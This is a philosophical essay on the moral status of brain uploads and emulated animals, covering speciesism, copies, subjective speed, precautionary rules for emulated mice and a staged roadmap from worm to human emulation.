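So some possible artificial intelligences would deserve about as much moral consideration as human beings. The argument covers only beings that reason, enjoy and suffer much as humans do, as a faithful conscious upload would.

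Premise 1 is hard to reject. Without it, somebody could claim that one twin matters less than the other and give no reason. Favouritism is consistent with the premise. A mother owes her own child more than a stranger's because of her relationship to the child, and she can still agree that both children have the same status.

Premise 2 depends on which differences are relevant. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that only psychological and social properties matter directly, and that a being's body or architecture matters only through its effects on these. They point out that all the well-known modern secular theories of moral status appeal to such properties. They also think that anyone who reads enough good science fiction about robots and simulated people will come to agree. The fiction is weaker evidence because, as they acknowledge, people can sympathize with a robot that feels nothing. Schwitzgebel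 once watched ASIMO, a small Honda robot, dance and kick footballs, and found it so cute that he would have been very reluctant to shoot it, though he was sure it had no feelings.

One objection to premise 2 is that artificial minds have less to lose because they can have backups. Schwitzgebel and Garza reply that engineers could build a mind as unique and fragile as a human being. This is enough for their conclusion, which concerns only *possible* minds, but it doesn't help an actual upload, because people can copy it. A better reply is that a backup changes how much is lost if somebody deletes the upload, but doesn't reduce the pain it feels from a backache.

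The owner of the computer might also claim that the upload owes its existence to him, so he may end it when he likes. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a robot with a human-like mind that costs $10 a month to run, and an owner who would rather spend the money on a magazine. They compare him to a couple who painlessly kill their son on his ninth birthday because they want to buy a boat. The boy had eight happy years and would never have existed if his parents had expected to support him until he was eighteen, but that doesn't excuse killing him. On this view, whoever starts running an upload takes on duties like a parent's and owes it more than they would owe a stranger.

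### What moral status rests on

People disagree about what gives a being moral status, and the disagreement matters more for some uploads than for others. We can compare a faithful upload, a damaged one that can feel pain and pleasure but can't reason or speak because of scanning errors, and an emulated mouse that we assume is also conscious.

| Ground of moral status | Faithful upload | Damaged upload | Emulated mouse |
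|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity to suffer | Its suffering counts as much as a human being's | Its suffering counts as much as anyone's comparable suffering | Its pain counts as much as a living mouse's |
| Rational agency | Full human status | Reduced status, or none | Little or none |
| Membership of the human species | Full human status if uploads are human, otherwise none | Same as the faithful upload | None |
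| Relationships with others | High if it keeps its family and friends | Raised if people still care for it | Raised if somebody keeps it as a pet |

People who base status on suffering usually also hold that comparable interests deserve equal consideration, whatever the species. *Science and Speciesism* identifies this principle as the basis of most criticism of human privilege. People who accept this principle can still think that deleting the mouse is less bad than deleting a person, since a person usually has plans that death would cut short. But they would think it wrong to hurt the mouse without a very good reason.

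Kantians tend to base moral status on rational agency. A faithful upload has it, but infants and people with severe dementia don't. *Eating Meat and Eating People* (Diamond, 1978) describes how Peter Singer and Tom Regan use such cases against people who think animals matter less because they can't talk. They argue that if the inability to talk justifies experimenting on an animal, it also justifies experimenting on a human being who can't talk. Likewise, a clinic that would delete a damaged upload because it can't reason needs to explain why it wouldn't treat a patient with advanced dementia the same way.

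According to *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023), the philosopher Shelly Kagan holds that a severely disabled human has a higher status than an animal with similar abilities, because the process that produced the human came close to producing someone with typical human abilities. This view would protect the patient. It would also protect the damaged upload, because a slightly better scan would have produced a faithful one.

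Relationships can raise a being's moral status but are a poor basis for it. If they were the only basis, an upload whose family had all died would matter less than an identical upload with a large family. Mary Anne Warren avoids this result by arguing that certain mental capacities are enough for moral status, and that relationships can raise the status of beings with lesser capacities, such as babies and pets.

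A faithful upload therefore does well on almost every view. The main exception is the view that being human matters in itself.

### The case for putting humans first

The philosopher Bernard Williams defends a version of that view in *The Human Prejudice*. He denies that there is any cosmic point of view from which human beings, or anything else, are important. He thinks humans are more important *to us*, and he doesn't find that surprising. If we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send help without asking how intelligent or self-aware they are.

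Critics call this *speciesism* and compare it to racism. Williams replies that racists who had to justify themselves made false claims about the intelligence or morals of other races, whereas "it's a human being" seems to work as a reason without any such support. He admits that this doesn't rule out prejudice, but he asks his critics why self-awareness or rationality should matter if being human doesn't. If these qualities matter because we value them, we value humanity too. If they matter because the world is simply better for containing them, the critics are relying on a cosmic point of view themselves.

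Utilitarians often appeal to an ideal observer who takes in everybody's suffering impartially. Williams thinks this observer's experience would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who was really guided by it would destroy the planet. Singer replied that the observer would also take in happiness, so only an extreme pessimist would expect that result. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams on the grounds that no sane person could feel all that suffering and find the pleasures much consolation. That may well be true, but it only shows that nobody could be the observer. Impartiality doesn't require feeling everyone's suffering, since a judge can compare two people's injuries fairly without feeling either.

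Another critic, Julian Savulescu, objects that species membership is arbitrary because it depends on chromosomes or on who can breed with whom. He imagines people discovering that half of humanity is made of silicon. They probably wouldn't mind much, and he concludes that species doesn't really matter to them. Grau concludes instead that people would go on calling both groups human, because they care about the everyday idea of the kind of being we are, which is older than genetics.

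If Grau is right, defenders of human priority can't exclude uploads just because they are made of silicon. It is less clear that they must include uploads, since Savulescu's silicon people have bodies and have always lived among everyone else. But an upload has a human past, speaks a human language and may have human children. Williams thinks the only moral question about other animals is how we should treat them, because they can't ask for a justification or understand one, but an upload could do both. It might also have a place in its old community, and Shulman and Bostrom (2020) note in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that people may have closer ties to some digital minds than to distant human strangers.

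Biological humans might still side with one another against uploads. Williams imagines benevolent aliens who want to painlessly rid humanity of its prejudices and some of its cultural peculiarities. Some people would resist in the name of humanity, and he thinks their loyalty to the species is an ethical idea that people already have. Singer answers that in such a conflict we should side with whoever is doing what is right, even against our own species.

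But even if Williams is right about the aliens, loyalty to a group usually justifies helping its members first, but it doesn't justify owning outsiders or hurting them for convenience. Grau doesn't try to settle how much being human counts, and he allows that a non-human could sometimes have an equal or higher status. The argument might therefore support giving a human patient the last hospital bed, but it doesn't justify ignoring an upload's pain.

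### Two copies of the same pain

Equal status leaves open how many beings there are to treat equally. If two computers run the same upload through the same hour of toothache, with identical inputs, we still have to decide whether that is one hour of pain or two.

Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that two runs of a program produce "twice as much" conscious experience as one. They don't argue for this, but there are good arguments for it. Suppose two machines run the same upload, in pain in identical virtual beds, and the pain counts only once. A nurse would have no reason to stop it on one machine, because the other would still be producing the same pain, and a nurse at the other machine could reason the same way. And if a fly buzzed past one of the beds, the two experiences would no longer be identical, so the amount of suffering would suddenly double.

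A pain doesn't have to be new to be bad for the person who has it, so pain in the second run would still matter even if that run, like a second printing of a novel, adds nothing new.

Deciding what counts as a second run is harder. To catch errors, engineers sometimes run the same calculation on two processors and compare the answers. If each processor produced its own pain, a clinic that ran a patient on such hardware would double the patient's suffering. Bostrom and Shulman limit their claim to independent runs, which leaves open how independent the runs have to be. One possible test is whether different things could happen to the two runs. Uploads in separate virtual rooms would pass, but paired processors controlling a single virtual body probably wouldn't.

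Copies may also need to be counted differently for pain and for death. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine that a being splits into five and somebody kills one of the five ten minutes later. This seems to them less of a tragedy than the death of someone who never split. The dead copy loses its own future, but nearly everything it remembered and cared about survives in the other four. If the killer had tortured it first, the existence of the other four would not have made the torture less bad.

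Giving every individual an equal share or an equal vote is difficult when people can split and merge at will. Schwitzgebel and Garza also describe a being that divides into a million, collects a million welfare payments of one cookie each, and merges again two days later. A government would have to decide whether the million had ever been separate claimants.

### An hour at ten times normal speed

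An upload on a fast computer can live through more than an hour while the clock on the wall advances by one. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine one that runs a thousand times faster than a brain. A second of clock time lasts about 17 minutes for the upload, and it can finish the newspaper and send a few emails while a coffee mug falls to the floor. In general,

$$\text{subjective time}=\text{clock time}\times\text{speed relative to a brain},$$

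so an upload that suffers for one clock hour at ten times normal speed suffers for ten subjective hours. This isn't like an hour in a waiting room that feels like ten. The upload could think ten hours' worth of thoughts and would remember ten hours of pain.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose that when the length of an experience matters morally, it should be measured in subjective time. They say they are stating this principle without arguing for it. The best reason to accept it is that if clock time counted instead, an operator could cut an upload's suffering by nine-tenths just by running the same program ten times faster. That is hard to believe, because the upload would go through exactly the same thoughts and groans in the same order and couldn't tell from the inside that anything had changed.

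A critic could reply that ordinary judgements about pain are based on brains that all run at about the same speed, so nobody has had to choose between the two measures. That is a reason for some caution, but not for preferring clock time.

Using subjective time would change some familiar decisions. A court that sentenced the thousandfold upload to four years by the clock would imprison it for 4,000 subjective years, while a sentence of four subjective years would be over in about a day and a half. A doctor with two patients in equal pain, one of them an upload running at ten times normal speed, should generally help the upload first, because it suffers ten hours of pain for each clock hour of delay. But if both patients' pain would stop by itself after one subjective hour, the upload's would end in six minutes, and the doctor might do more good by starting with the other patient.

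Running an upload faster can produce the same total suffering as copying it. Ten copies in pain for an hour at normal speed suffer for ten hours in total. One upload in pain for an hour at ten times normal speed also experiences ten hours of suffering, but it endures all of them itself, without a break. Anyone who thinks long suffering is worse than the same amount spread over many people will think the second case is worse.

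### More welfare or higher status

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two ways in which a digital mind could have a stronger claim than a human being. A *super-beneficiary* gets far more well-being than a human could from the same resources. A *super-patient* has a higher moral status, so that even an equal benefit to it would matter more. If status works as a multiplier, as it does in Kagan's theory, the difference is easy to write down. Let $b$ be the benefit a being gets from some resource and $m$ its moral status, with $m=1$ for a human being. The strength of its claim is then

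$$C=m\times b.$$

A super-beneficiary has an unusually large $b$, and a super-patient has $m>1$.

Uploads could have very strong claims without being super-patients. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year each. That is 120 times as much life, so if $m=1$ for everybody, the uploads' combined claim to the energy is 120 times as strong as the human's. Shulman and Bostrom also describe minds that could feel pleasures beyond any human range, but an upload copies a human brain, so it would start with human feelings. Uploads' advantage would come mostly from their speed, low energy needs and numbers.

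In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* (2022), David Mathers objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to confuse individuals with groups. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual, but the first route they list to becoming one is fast reproduction, which could let digital minds outnumber humans. A million ordinary people have a stronger combined claim than one person, though none of them is a super-beneficiary. The objection is correct, but uploads could still have overwhelming claims as a group even if no single upload benefited more than a human would.

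Many people also reject the idea that resources should go to whoever would gain the most. Shulman and Bostrom reply that more widely accepted principles lead to similar conflicts. If every person is entitled to a basic income, a population of uploads that copies itself quickly could exhaust the budget, or push the equal payment below what a biological human needs to live. Nicholas Agar concludes that humans have reason not to create beings with such strong claims. His argument gives no reason to discount their interests once they exist.

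Super-patients are more controversial. Some philosophers hold that humans already have full moral status and that nothing can have more. Kagan disagrees, because the mental abilities that are supposed to give humans their status come in degrees and could exceed the human range. But human abilities vary too, which is a problem for his view. In a passage Grau quotes, Savulescu accepts on similar grounds that smarter people have more of a right to live, a conclusion most people would find repugnant. *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality* quotes Singer's view that the claim to equality never rested on intelligence or any other ability.

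A threshold avoids Savulescu's conclusion, because every being with enough rational capacity would have the same full status, however clever it was. Defenders of a threshold still have to explain why it lies at or below the level of ordinary human beings, since that placement looks suspiciously convenient. But if they are right, a faithful upload and its original both have full status.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries would receive 99.99 per cent of resources and humans the remaining 0.01 per cent. By utilitarian standards, this would be almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think humans could also do very well, but only because they expect digital minds to create astronomical wealth; in a poorer world, a 0.01 per cent share could leave humans starving.

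### An upload that feels nothing

If the upload is not conscious, anyone who bases moral status on suffering will say that nobody owes it anything for its own sake. Bostrom and Yudkowsky leave the question open. They point out that an artificial mind might have everything else that makes someone a person without being conscious. They add that few philosophers have asked what moral status such a mind would have, because people ordinarily assume that every person can feel.

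An unconscious upload could make plans, give reasons and object to its own deletion, so somebody who bases moral status on rational agency could say that it still has a claim. Theories on which a being's life goes well when its preferences are satisfied might also include the upload, because on a functionalist account a preference is whatever best explains goal-directed behaviour. Shulman and Bostrom note that attributing preferences in this sense doesn't depend on controversial assumptions about machine consciousness. But a thermostat might then have preferences too, so some theories count only preferences that a being endorses or that come with suitable behaviour. An upload that wanted to see its daughter, and was glad to want this, might well qualify. Still, it is hard to see why frustrating a desire would be bad *for* a being that felt nothing, not even disappointment.

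The upload's family and its original could also have claims. If a clinic had promised the original that it would keep his upload running, deleting it would break that promise, and his daughter might be heartbroken. People also treat the dead with respect, even though the dead feel nothing. Grau, borrowing an example from Diamond, observes that we don't eat our dead. Someone who shares Williams's outlook might think that an unconscious upload of a human being deserves similar respect, and that using it as a target in a game would be wrong even if it could never suffer.

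## Acting while consciousness remains unproved

Suppose a laboratory wants to test a painful procedure, and can use either live mice or a faithful emulation of one mouse. When a technician pinches its virtual tail, the emulation squeaks, pulls away and licks the spot, as the original mouse did. If the emulation is conscious, its pain counts as much as a living mouse's. The staff can't find out whether it is, but they still have to decide whether to run the experiment. Philosophers and scientists have proposed conflicting rules for such cases.

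### Assuming the most

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a *principle of assuming the most*, which is quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*. Under this principle, researchers should assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it as they would treat the original. Mice feel pain, so researchers must act as if an emulated mouse does too. If an ethics committee would forbid a procedure on a living mouse, it should also forbid it on the emulation. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg suggests that researchers might avoid causing pain by giving virtual painkillers or leaving the pain systems out of the simulation.

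The principle is easy to follow, because committees already have standards for mice and don't need a theory of consciousness to apply them. But it doesn't account for how likely the emulation is to feel anything. A crude model and a nearly perfect copy get the same protection if both count as emulations of a mouse. Somebody therefore has to decide how faithful a model must be to count as one, which brings back much of the uncertainty the principle was supposed to avoid.

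It also gives a strange answer when the staff compare the emulation with live animals. If every run counts as one mouse, 101 runs are worse than hurting 100 live mice, even if the live mice almost certainly suffer and the software probably doesn't. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), a summary of Sandberg's talk, describes an emulation as the ideal lab animal and the natural end point of replacing animal experiments with simulations. Taken literally, his principle would often stop laboratories from making that replacement. He could restrict it to emulations the staff have already decided to use, but they would then need another rule for that decision.

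The principle also does not assume the most, because an emulation could suffer more than the original did. A scanning error might leave a pain circuit permanently active, so that the emulation suffered constantly although the original mouse had been comfortable. Staff who assumed only that the emulation had the original's mental properties would have no reason to check for this.

### Weighting harm by its probability

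The philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long start from the premise, quoted in *Artificial Persons* (2026) and central to their argument, that humans have a duty to extend moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious. *When Should We Protect AI?* (Mikeda 2026) gives their threshold as about one in a thousand. Sebo and Long suspect that even smaller chances matter, but chose a figure that sceptics would find hard to reject. They compare ignoring such a chance to drunk driving, which is wrong even though most drunk drivers get home without hurting anyone.

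Passing the threshold doesn't settle how much a being's interests count. The staff could count every possible harm in full, which would lead back to Sandberg's answer. Or they could multiply the harm by its probability, as *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) does with the formula

$$\text{net suffering risk}=p(C)\times n\times d,$$

where $p(C)$ is the probability that a type of system is conscious, $n$ is the number of such systems, and $d$ is how badly each might suffer.

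### An illustration: 100 live mice or thousands of runs

The numbers in this illustration are invented. An emulated experiment would replace an experiment on 100 live mice, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the emulation suffers as a mouse would. Each run puts one emulated mouse through the procedure once. Let $d=1$ be the suffering of one live mouse, and assume that the live mice certainly suffer.

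With 1,000 runs, the expected harm is $0.05\times 1{,}000=50$ mice, so the emulation is the kinder choice. With 10,000 runs it is 500 mice, and the laboratory would do less expected harm by using the live animals. The two experiments break even at

$$n=\frac{100}{0.05}=2{,}000\text{ runs}.$$

The break-even point depends heavily on the probability, as the table shows. Each entry is the expected harm, measured in live mice.

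| Runs | 1% chance of suffering | 5% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 100 | 400 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 500 | 2,000 |

A laboratory could easily reach 10,000 runs. It has to buy, house and feed every live mouse, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that once the hardware exists, exact copies of software are quick and easy to make. A team that would have tested five doses on 20 live mice each might test 500 doses on 20 emulated mice each, just because it could. Easy copying can therefore reverse the verdict, and a committee that approves the emulation without limiting the number of runs hasn't really decided whether the experiment is acceptable.

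The expected figure of 500 mice also does not show how the risk is distributed. All the runs use the same kind of emulation on the same kind of hardware, so probably either all of them cause suffering or none do. In that case, there is a 95 per cent chance that nothing suffers and a 5 per cent chance of as much suffering as 10,000 mice would endure. Someone especially anxious to avoid the worst outcome would stop well before 2,000 runs.

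Whether every run adds to the harm depends on how copies count, the subject of *Replication Ethics* (2017). Anyone who thinks that exact repetitions of an experience add no harm would count only the runs that differ. In practice this would change little, because a laboratory learns nothing from a run identical to the last one and would vary the dose or the starting conditions. A virtual painkiller would make more difference. If it halved the suffering in each run, the break-even point would double to 4,000 runs.

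The threshold works badly for software. Suppose a mouse emulation has a 0.05 per cent chance of suffering, below the threshold of one in a thousand, and a company runs it a billion times. The expected harm equals the suffering of 500,000 mice, but the company may ignore it under the threshold. Applying the threshold to the whole project doesn't help. If either every run suffers or none does, the chance that the project causes any suffering is still only 0.05 per cent.

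Dropping the threshold causes the opposite problem, because almost any program has some tiny chance of being conscious, and enough copies of a spreadsheet could then outweigh the live mice. People who weight harm by its probability therefore have to either ignore some enormous possible harms or let very improbable ones dominate their decisions. I don't think anyone has found a satisfying threshold.

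The staff also need a basis for the 5 per cent. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes an attempt to estimate such probabilities, partly to help people decide when to take precautions and which ones. The model's results strongly favour consciousness in chickens and very strongly favour it in humans. These results are sensible, but most people already believed both, and being right about chickens is only weak evidence that a model would be right about an emulated mouse. A convinced functionalist might still put the chance at 80 per cent and break even at 125 runs, while a biological theorist might put it at 1 per cent and break even at 10,000.

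### Proportionate precautions

The philosopher Jonathan Birch asks whether there is a realistic possibility that a being is *sentient*, meaning that it can have experiences that feel good or bad. According to Mikeda, Birch and colleagues adapted the precautionary principle from environmental policy to animals in 2021. They argued that when an animal's sentience is a realistic possibility, people should take that possibility into account in decisions that affect the animal. Their work informed Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, and Birch developed the approach in his book *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). He thinks precautions should be proportionate to the risk, strong enough to deal with it but no more burdensome than necessary.

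There is good evidence that living mice feel pain, and the emulation reproduces the circuits involved. Unless the staff are nearly certain that consciousness requires living tissue, they should treat the emulation's suffering as a realistic possibility. They could end each run as soon as it has produced its data, relieve any pain where this wouldn't spoil the result, and limit the number of runs. A ban would probably be disproportionate if it sent the laboratory back to live mice, but unlimited runs with no pain relief would show too little caution.

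Under this approach, nobody has to pretend to know whether the chance is 5 per cent or 2 per cent. But two reasonable committees could disagree about what is realistic or proportionate, and Birch would leave such judgements to citizens' panels. A panel that wanted to limit the number of runs would still have to choose between 1,000 and 10,000, which would be hard without something like the calculation above.

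Mikeda tries to make the precautions more definite by listing duties that become stricter as the evidence of consciousness grows. If there is weak evidence that a system can suffer, its makers should avoid activating its aversive signals needlessly. If the evidence is stronger, they must monitor its welfare and minimise its aversive states. At the highest level of evidence, they need a strong justification for any use that harms it. Protection against deletion depends on separate evidence that the system has a continuing sense of itself, so an emulated mouse might be entitled to pain relief but not to be kept running.

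Mikeda offers two ways of combining evidence about different abilities, and they could give different results for the mouse. In one, the levels are nested, and a system must show some awareness of its own processing before its pain counts as something it experiences. If mice lack that awareness, the staff would only have to document the design and avoid gratuitous harm. Living mice would then get the same low rating, which is a good reason to doubt this method. The other method counts the evidence, so moderately strong evidence of suffering would be enough to require welfare monitoring and an ethical review.

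Both versions also rely on indicators from a research programme that adopts functionalism as a working hypothesis. The emulated mouse might satisfy many of them because it copies a brain that does. But this is strong evidence of consciousness only if functionalism is true, which is the main thing sceptics about emulations doubt.

### When matching behaviour is enough

In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, Danaher defends *ethical behaviourism*, the view that if a robot consistently behaves roughly as some being with moral status does, people should give it the same status. He accepts that consciousness may be what really matters, but argues that behaviour has to be sufficient evidence of it because nobody can observe another being's experience directly. He would even give full human status to a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that acts exactly like a person but feels nothing,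 because nobody could tell it apart from a person.

People believe that living mice feel pain partly because they squeak and pull away. Since the emulation does both, Danaher would say that the staff must either protect it as they protect mice or reconsider why they protect mice. A single squeak isn't enough evidence. He imagines a friend who limps into your office complaining of a sore leg but is jumping up and down the next day. The staff could run similar checks on the emulation, such as whether it prefers virtual water containing a painkiller when injured and loses interest in it after healing. If it passed, each run would count as one mouse, as it does for Sandberg, and the emulation would be the worse choice after 100 runs.

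An obvious objection is that the emulation squeaks because engineers copied a brain that squeaks. Danaher discusses Michael Hauskeller's version, which is that a robot's behaviour shows nothing morally significant if its programming can explain it. Danaher replies that genetically engineered babies would deserve the same status as other children, even though people had designed them. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection that copied behaviour is poor evidence of consciousness, because we would have plenty of other evidence that the babies were conscious, including their living brains.

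*Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020) argues that the strongest version of the theory relies on inference to the best explanation. Pain is part of the best explanation of why a living mouse squeaks. But an accurate emulation would squeak, and an upload would claim to be conscious, whether or not it felt anything.

Danaher has a partial answer, because he counts the observable workings of a brain as behaviour. This would help with a case like the virtual fly that walked realistically with a worm's wiring, since its internal activity wouldn't match a fly's. Henry Shevlin would go further and compare how two systems think instead of how they act. Danaher rejects that proposal in *What Matters for Moral Status* (2021), but a faithful emulation would pass either test.

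But once internal activity counts, the staff have to decide which activity to compare. The emulation's simulated neurons fire in the same pattern as the mouse's, but its transistors don't, and according to integrated information theory only the transistors count. Under ethical behaviourism, the staff can't choose between the two comparisons unless they already have a view about consciousness.

*Artificial Persons* describes an earlier argument that three attractive claims can't all be true:

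1. Being conscious is more than being disposed to behave in certain ways.
2. A being deserves moral consideration only if it is conscious.
3. A being deserves the same consideration as any recognised moral patient whose behaviour it matches.

If an unconscious emulation behaved like a mouse, claim 2 would imply that it deserved nothing and claim 3 that it deserved what a mouse deserves. Danaher can avoid this conflict by treating claim 3 as a rule about evidence, so that the staff would be justified in protecting the emulation even if it had no moral status. *Artificial Persons* rejects claim 2 and holds that AI systems could have moral standing without any experience. That view might help an upload that could reason and object to its treatment, but it's less clear what an unconscious mouse emulation could be owed.

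### Copies and irreversible loss

Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, suggests a rule that doesn't mention experience. He opposes any irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts or perspectives, except possibly by their owner, and thinks the destruction is worse the more valuable and harder to replace they are. Deleting the last copy of an emulated person would be like murder, because society would permanently lose a unique store of knowledge and experience. Deleting a copy that somebody could restore from a backup would be at worst like property damage.

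Under the *no-cloning theorem* of quantum mechanics, no physical procedure can duplicate an arbitrary quantum state. Aaronson explores the idea that a brain's choices depend partly on quantum-level details. If they do, nobody could make a perfect backup of a living brain, which could justify treating biological brains differently from uploads without any prejudice in favour of living tissue. He doesn't claim that brains work this way, and says he remains sceptical of the larger picture the idea belongs to.

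In the case of the mouse, the rule favours the emulation, however many times the laboratory runs it. If the staff keep the original file, they can delete 10,000 copies and lose only what the copies learned during the experiment. But if they killed 100 live mice, nobody could restore them. Deleting the only emulation would be more serious than deleting spare copies, especially if it had taken years to build.

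But a backup doesn't prevent pain, which is the laboratory's main problem, so the staff can't use Aaronson's rule to decide whether to run the experiment. The rule might help them decide what to do with the emulation afterwards.

Under the rule, killing a person would also be much less serious if somebody had secretly made a perfect backup of him, even though he didn't know about the backup and might not regard the restored person as himself. Aaronson also makes the wrong depend on what the rest of society loses, which seems to leave out the victim. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) objects more generally that people who give duplicable beings a lower status overvalue being impossible to duplicate. I think copyability affects how bad a deletion is, but it can't be the only thing that matters.

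### Mistakes in both directions

The table shows what each rule implies for the laboratory, using the 5 per cent estimate where a rule needs one.

| Rule | How one run counts | 1,000 runs or 100 live mice? | 10,000 runs or 100 live mice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming the most | As one mouse | Live mice | Live mice |
| Weighting by probability | As 0.05 of a mouse | Emulation | Live mice |
| Proportionate precautions | No fixed number | Probably the emulation, with pain relief | Probably fewer runs |
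| Ethical behaviourism | As one mouse, if its behaviour matches | Live mice | Live mice |
| Aaronson's rule | As almost no loss, if a backup exists | Emulation, but pain is left out | Emulation, but pain is left out |

The staff can go wrong by hurting an emulation that suffers or by protecting one that feels nothing. If they choose 10,000 runs and the emulation does suffer, they cause as much suffering as 10,000 mice would feel, when they could have hurt only 100. The mistake adds the suffering of 9,900 mice. If they choose the live animals and the emulation would have felt nothing, 100 mice suffer needlessly. With a 5 per cent chance that the emulation suffers, the expected harm from wrongly using it is $0.05\times 9{,}900=495$, and the expected harm from wrongly using the animals is $0.95\times 100=95$. With 1,000 runs, the expected harms are 45 and 95, so using the animals becomes the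 greater risk.

*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* reports that many theorists would rather err on the side of attributing consciousness, because failing to recognise a conscious being is likely to do more harm than wrongly recognising an unconscious one. That is often right, since being kind to an unfeeling program may waste only some electricity. In the laboratory, however, caution towards the software can mean hurting live mice instead, and the principle doesn't tell the staff which risk to take. Patients might also be harmed if the restrictions delayed a treatment, and the theorists' comparison leaves them out entirely.

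People may also be biased toward one mistake or the other. A team that has already put an emulation through 10,000 painful trials will badly want to believe that it felt nothing. The public, on the other hand, might grow fond of an emulated mouse that squeaks on a screen and care more about it than about a live rat in a cage that nobody sees.

The downsides of a precaution often matter more than the exact probability of suffering. If leaving out a pain circuit wouldn't affect the results, the staff should leave it out even if the chance of suffering is far below 5 per cent. Cancelling the experiment or replacing the emulation with live animals needs a stronger justification.

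The costs could be much larger with human emulations. Sandberg tells Live Science that it is better to assume that emulated people feel and have rights, even if we have doubts. But early scans might produce badly damaged uploads. In a passage that BioEdge quotes, he warns that if it would be wrong to let a comparable human patient die, it would be wrong to switch off the upload. Researchers could end up caring for many uploads with no realistic hope of a cure. If none of the uploads felt anything, the money spent on them could have treated human patients instead. Pausing the uploads and storing their files would be much cheaper, and would stop any pain without destroying anything. But if they are conscious, never being restarted may be little better for them than death.

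## Running the experiments, from emulated animals to the first person

Researchers expect to emulate worms, then insects, mice and larger mammals, before anyone emulates a person. Sandberg predicted that the earliest attempts would use animals with well-defined nervous systems, such as pond snails and fruit flies, according to Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*.

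This order suits engineers, because small brains are cheaper to scan and easier to check. It also makes moral sense, because early emulations will contain the most mistakes, and a worm or a fly is less likely than a mouse to suffer from them.

### What each animal should establish

An emulated roundworm should show that researchers can get from a wiring diagram to the activity of a living nervous system. Nobody has done this yet, including OpenWorm, an open-science project to model *C. elegans* in software. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) cites recordings showing that the worm's wiring alone poorly predicts how activity spreads, because its neurons also signal to each other outside their synapses.

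Researchers moved on to the fruit fly anyway, for some good reasons. Most worm neurons don't fire *spikes*, the brief electrical pulses that simple neuron models reproduce best. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, adds that fly brains differ little from one animal to the next, and that their wiring drives much of the flies' behaviour. The fly might therefore be easier to emulate than the worm, even though its brain is hundreds of times bigger. A fly emulation should predict behaviour that wasn't in the data used to build it.

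Learning shapes the mammalian cortex much more than it shapes a fly's brain, so success with flies wouldn't show that a scan can capture what an individual has learned. A mouse emulation should mainly establish whether it can. A laboratory could teach one mouse a maze, scan its brain, and see whether the emulation can follow the route when an emulation of an untrained littermate can't. A larger mammal would then test whether the method works on a brain closer to human size and whether the emulation stays stable for months.

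The table turns this order into a set of conditions for going on.

| Step | What it should establish | What should stop the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | Simulated neurons behave like recorded ones | The model matches only the recordings used to tune it |
| Fruit fly | The model predicts new behaviour, from sensation to movement | A scrambled wiring diagram does just as well |
| Mouse | The emulation keeps what one animal learned, and staff can recognise and relieve its distress | Memories are missing, or the animal shows distress that nobody can explain |
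| Larger mammal | The method works on a large brain for a long time | The emulation slowly deteriorates |
| First human | The upload remembers and reasons as the original did | The upload suffers in ways staff can't relieve |

A strict reading of the first condition would have stopped work on flies. That seems excessive, since the failure with the worm may be due to the worm's own peculiarities and a crude fly model is unlikely to hurt anything. Strictness matters more between the fly and the mouse, because there is good evidence that living mice feel pain. Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, nevertheless planned in March 2026 to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Startbase's *Neuroscience & AI* reports that a mouse has about 70 million neurons, around 560 times as many as a fly, and that the company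 is also collecting recordings from living tissue.

### How the fly model works

Shiu and colleagues built their model from a connectome of the adult fly's central brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. They gave every neuron the same properties. Each one adds up the signals it receives and fires when its voltage gets high enough:

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt}=\frac{g_i-(v_i-V_{\text{rest}})}{T}.$$

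Here $v_i$ is the voltage of neuron $i$, $g_i$ is its current input, $V_{\text{rest}}$ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and $T$ sets how quickly the voltage responds. When neuron $j$ fires, the input to neuron $i$ changes by

$$w_{ji}=\pm 0.275\text{ mV}\times(\text{number of synapses from }j\text{ to }i).$$

The sign is positive if $j$ excites other neurons and negative if it inhibits them. The input fades within a few milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts before then, neuron $i$ fires and its voltage returns to rest.

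All of these numbers except 0.275 came from earlier research. Shiu and colleagues chose that one by trial and error, so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second would make a motor neuron fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. That neuron lifts the proboscis, the mouthpart a fly extends to feed.

Shiu and colleagues then tested the model against living flies. In one test, they stimulated 106 types of neuron in the model and used light to activate the same types in real flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the proboscis extend, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 wouldn't, and was wrong about 4. Of all 164 predictions they could check, 91 per cent agreed with the experiments.

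That figure overstates the model's skill a little, because most types of neuron don't move the proboscis. Guessing "no" every time would have been right for 92 of the 106. Without this test, the model's accuracy was 84 per cent, which is still impressive for a model with one adjustable number. The wiring also clearly mattered. Sugar activated the motor neuron in every simulation with the real connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 after Shiu and colleagues shuffled them.

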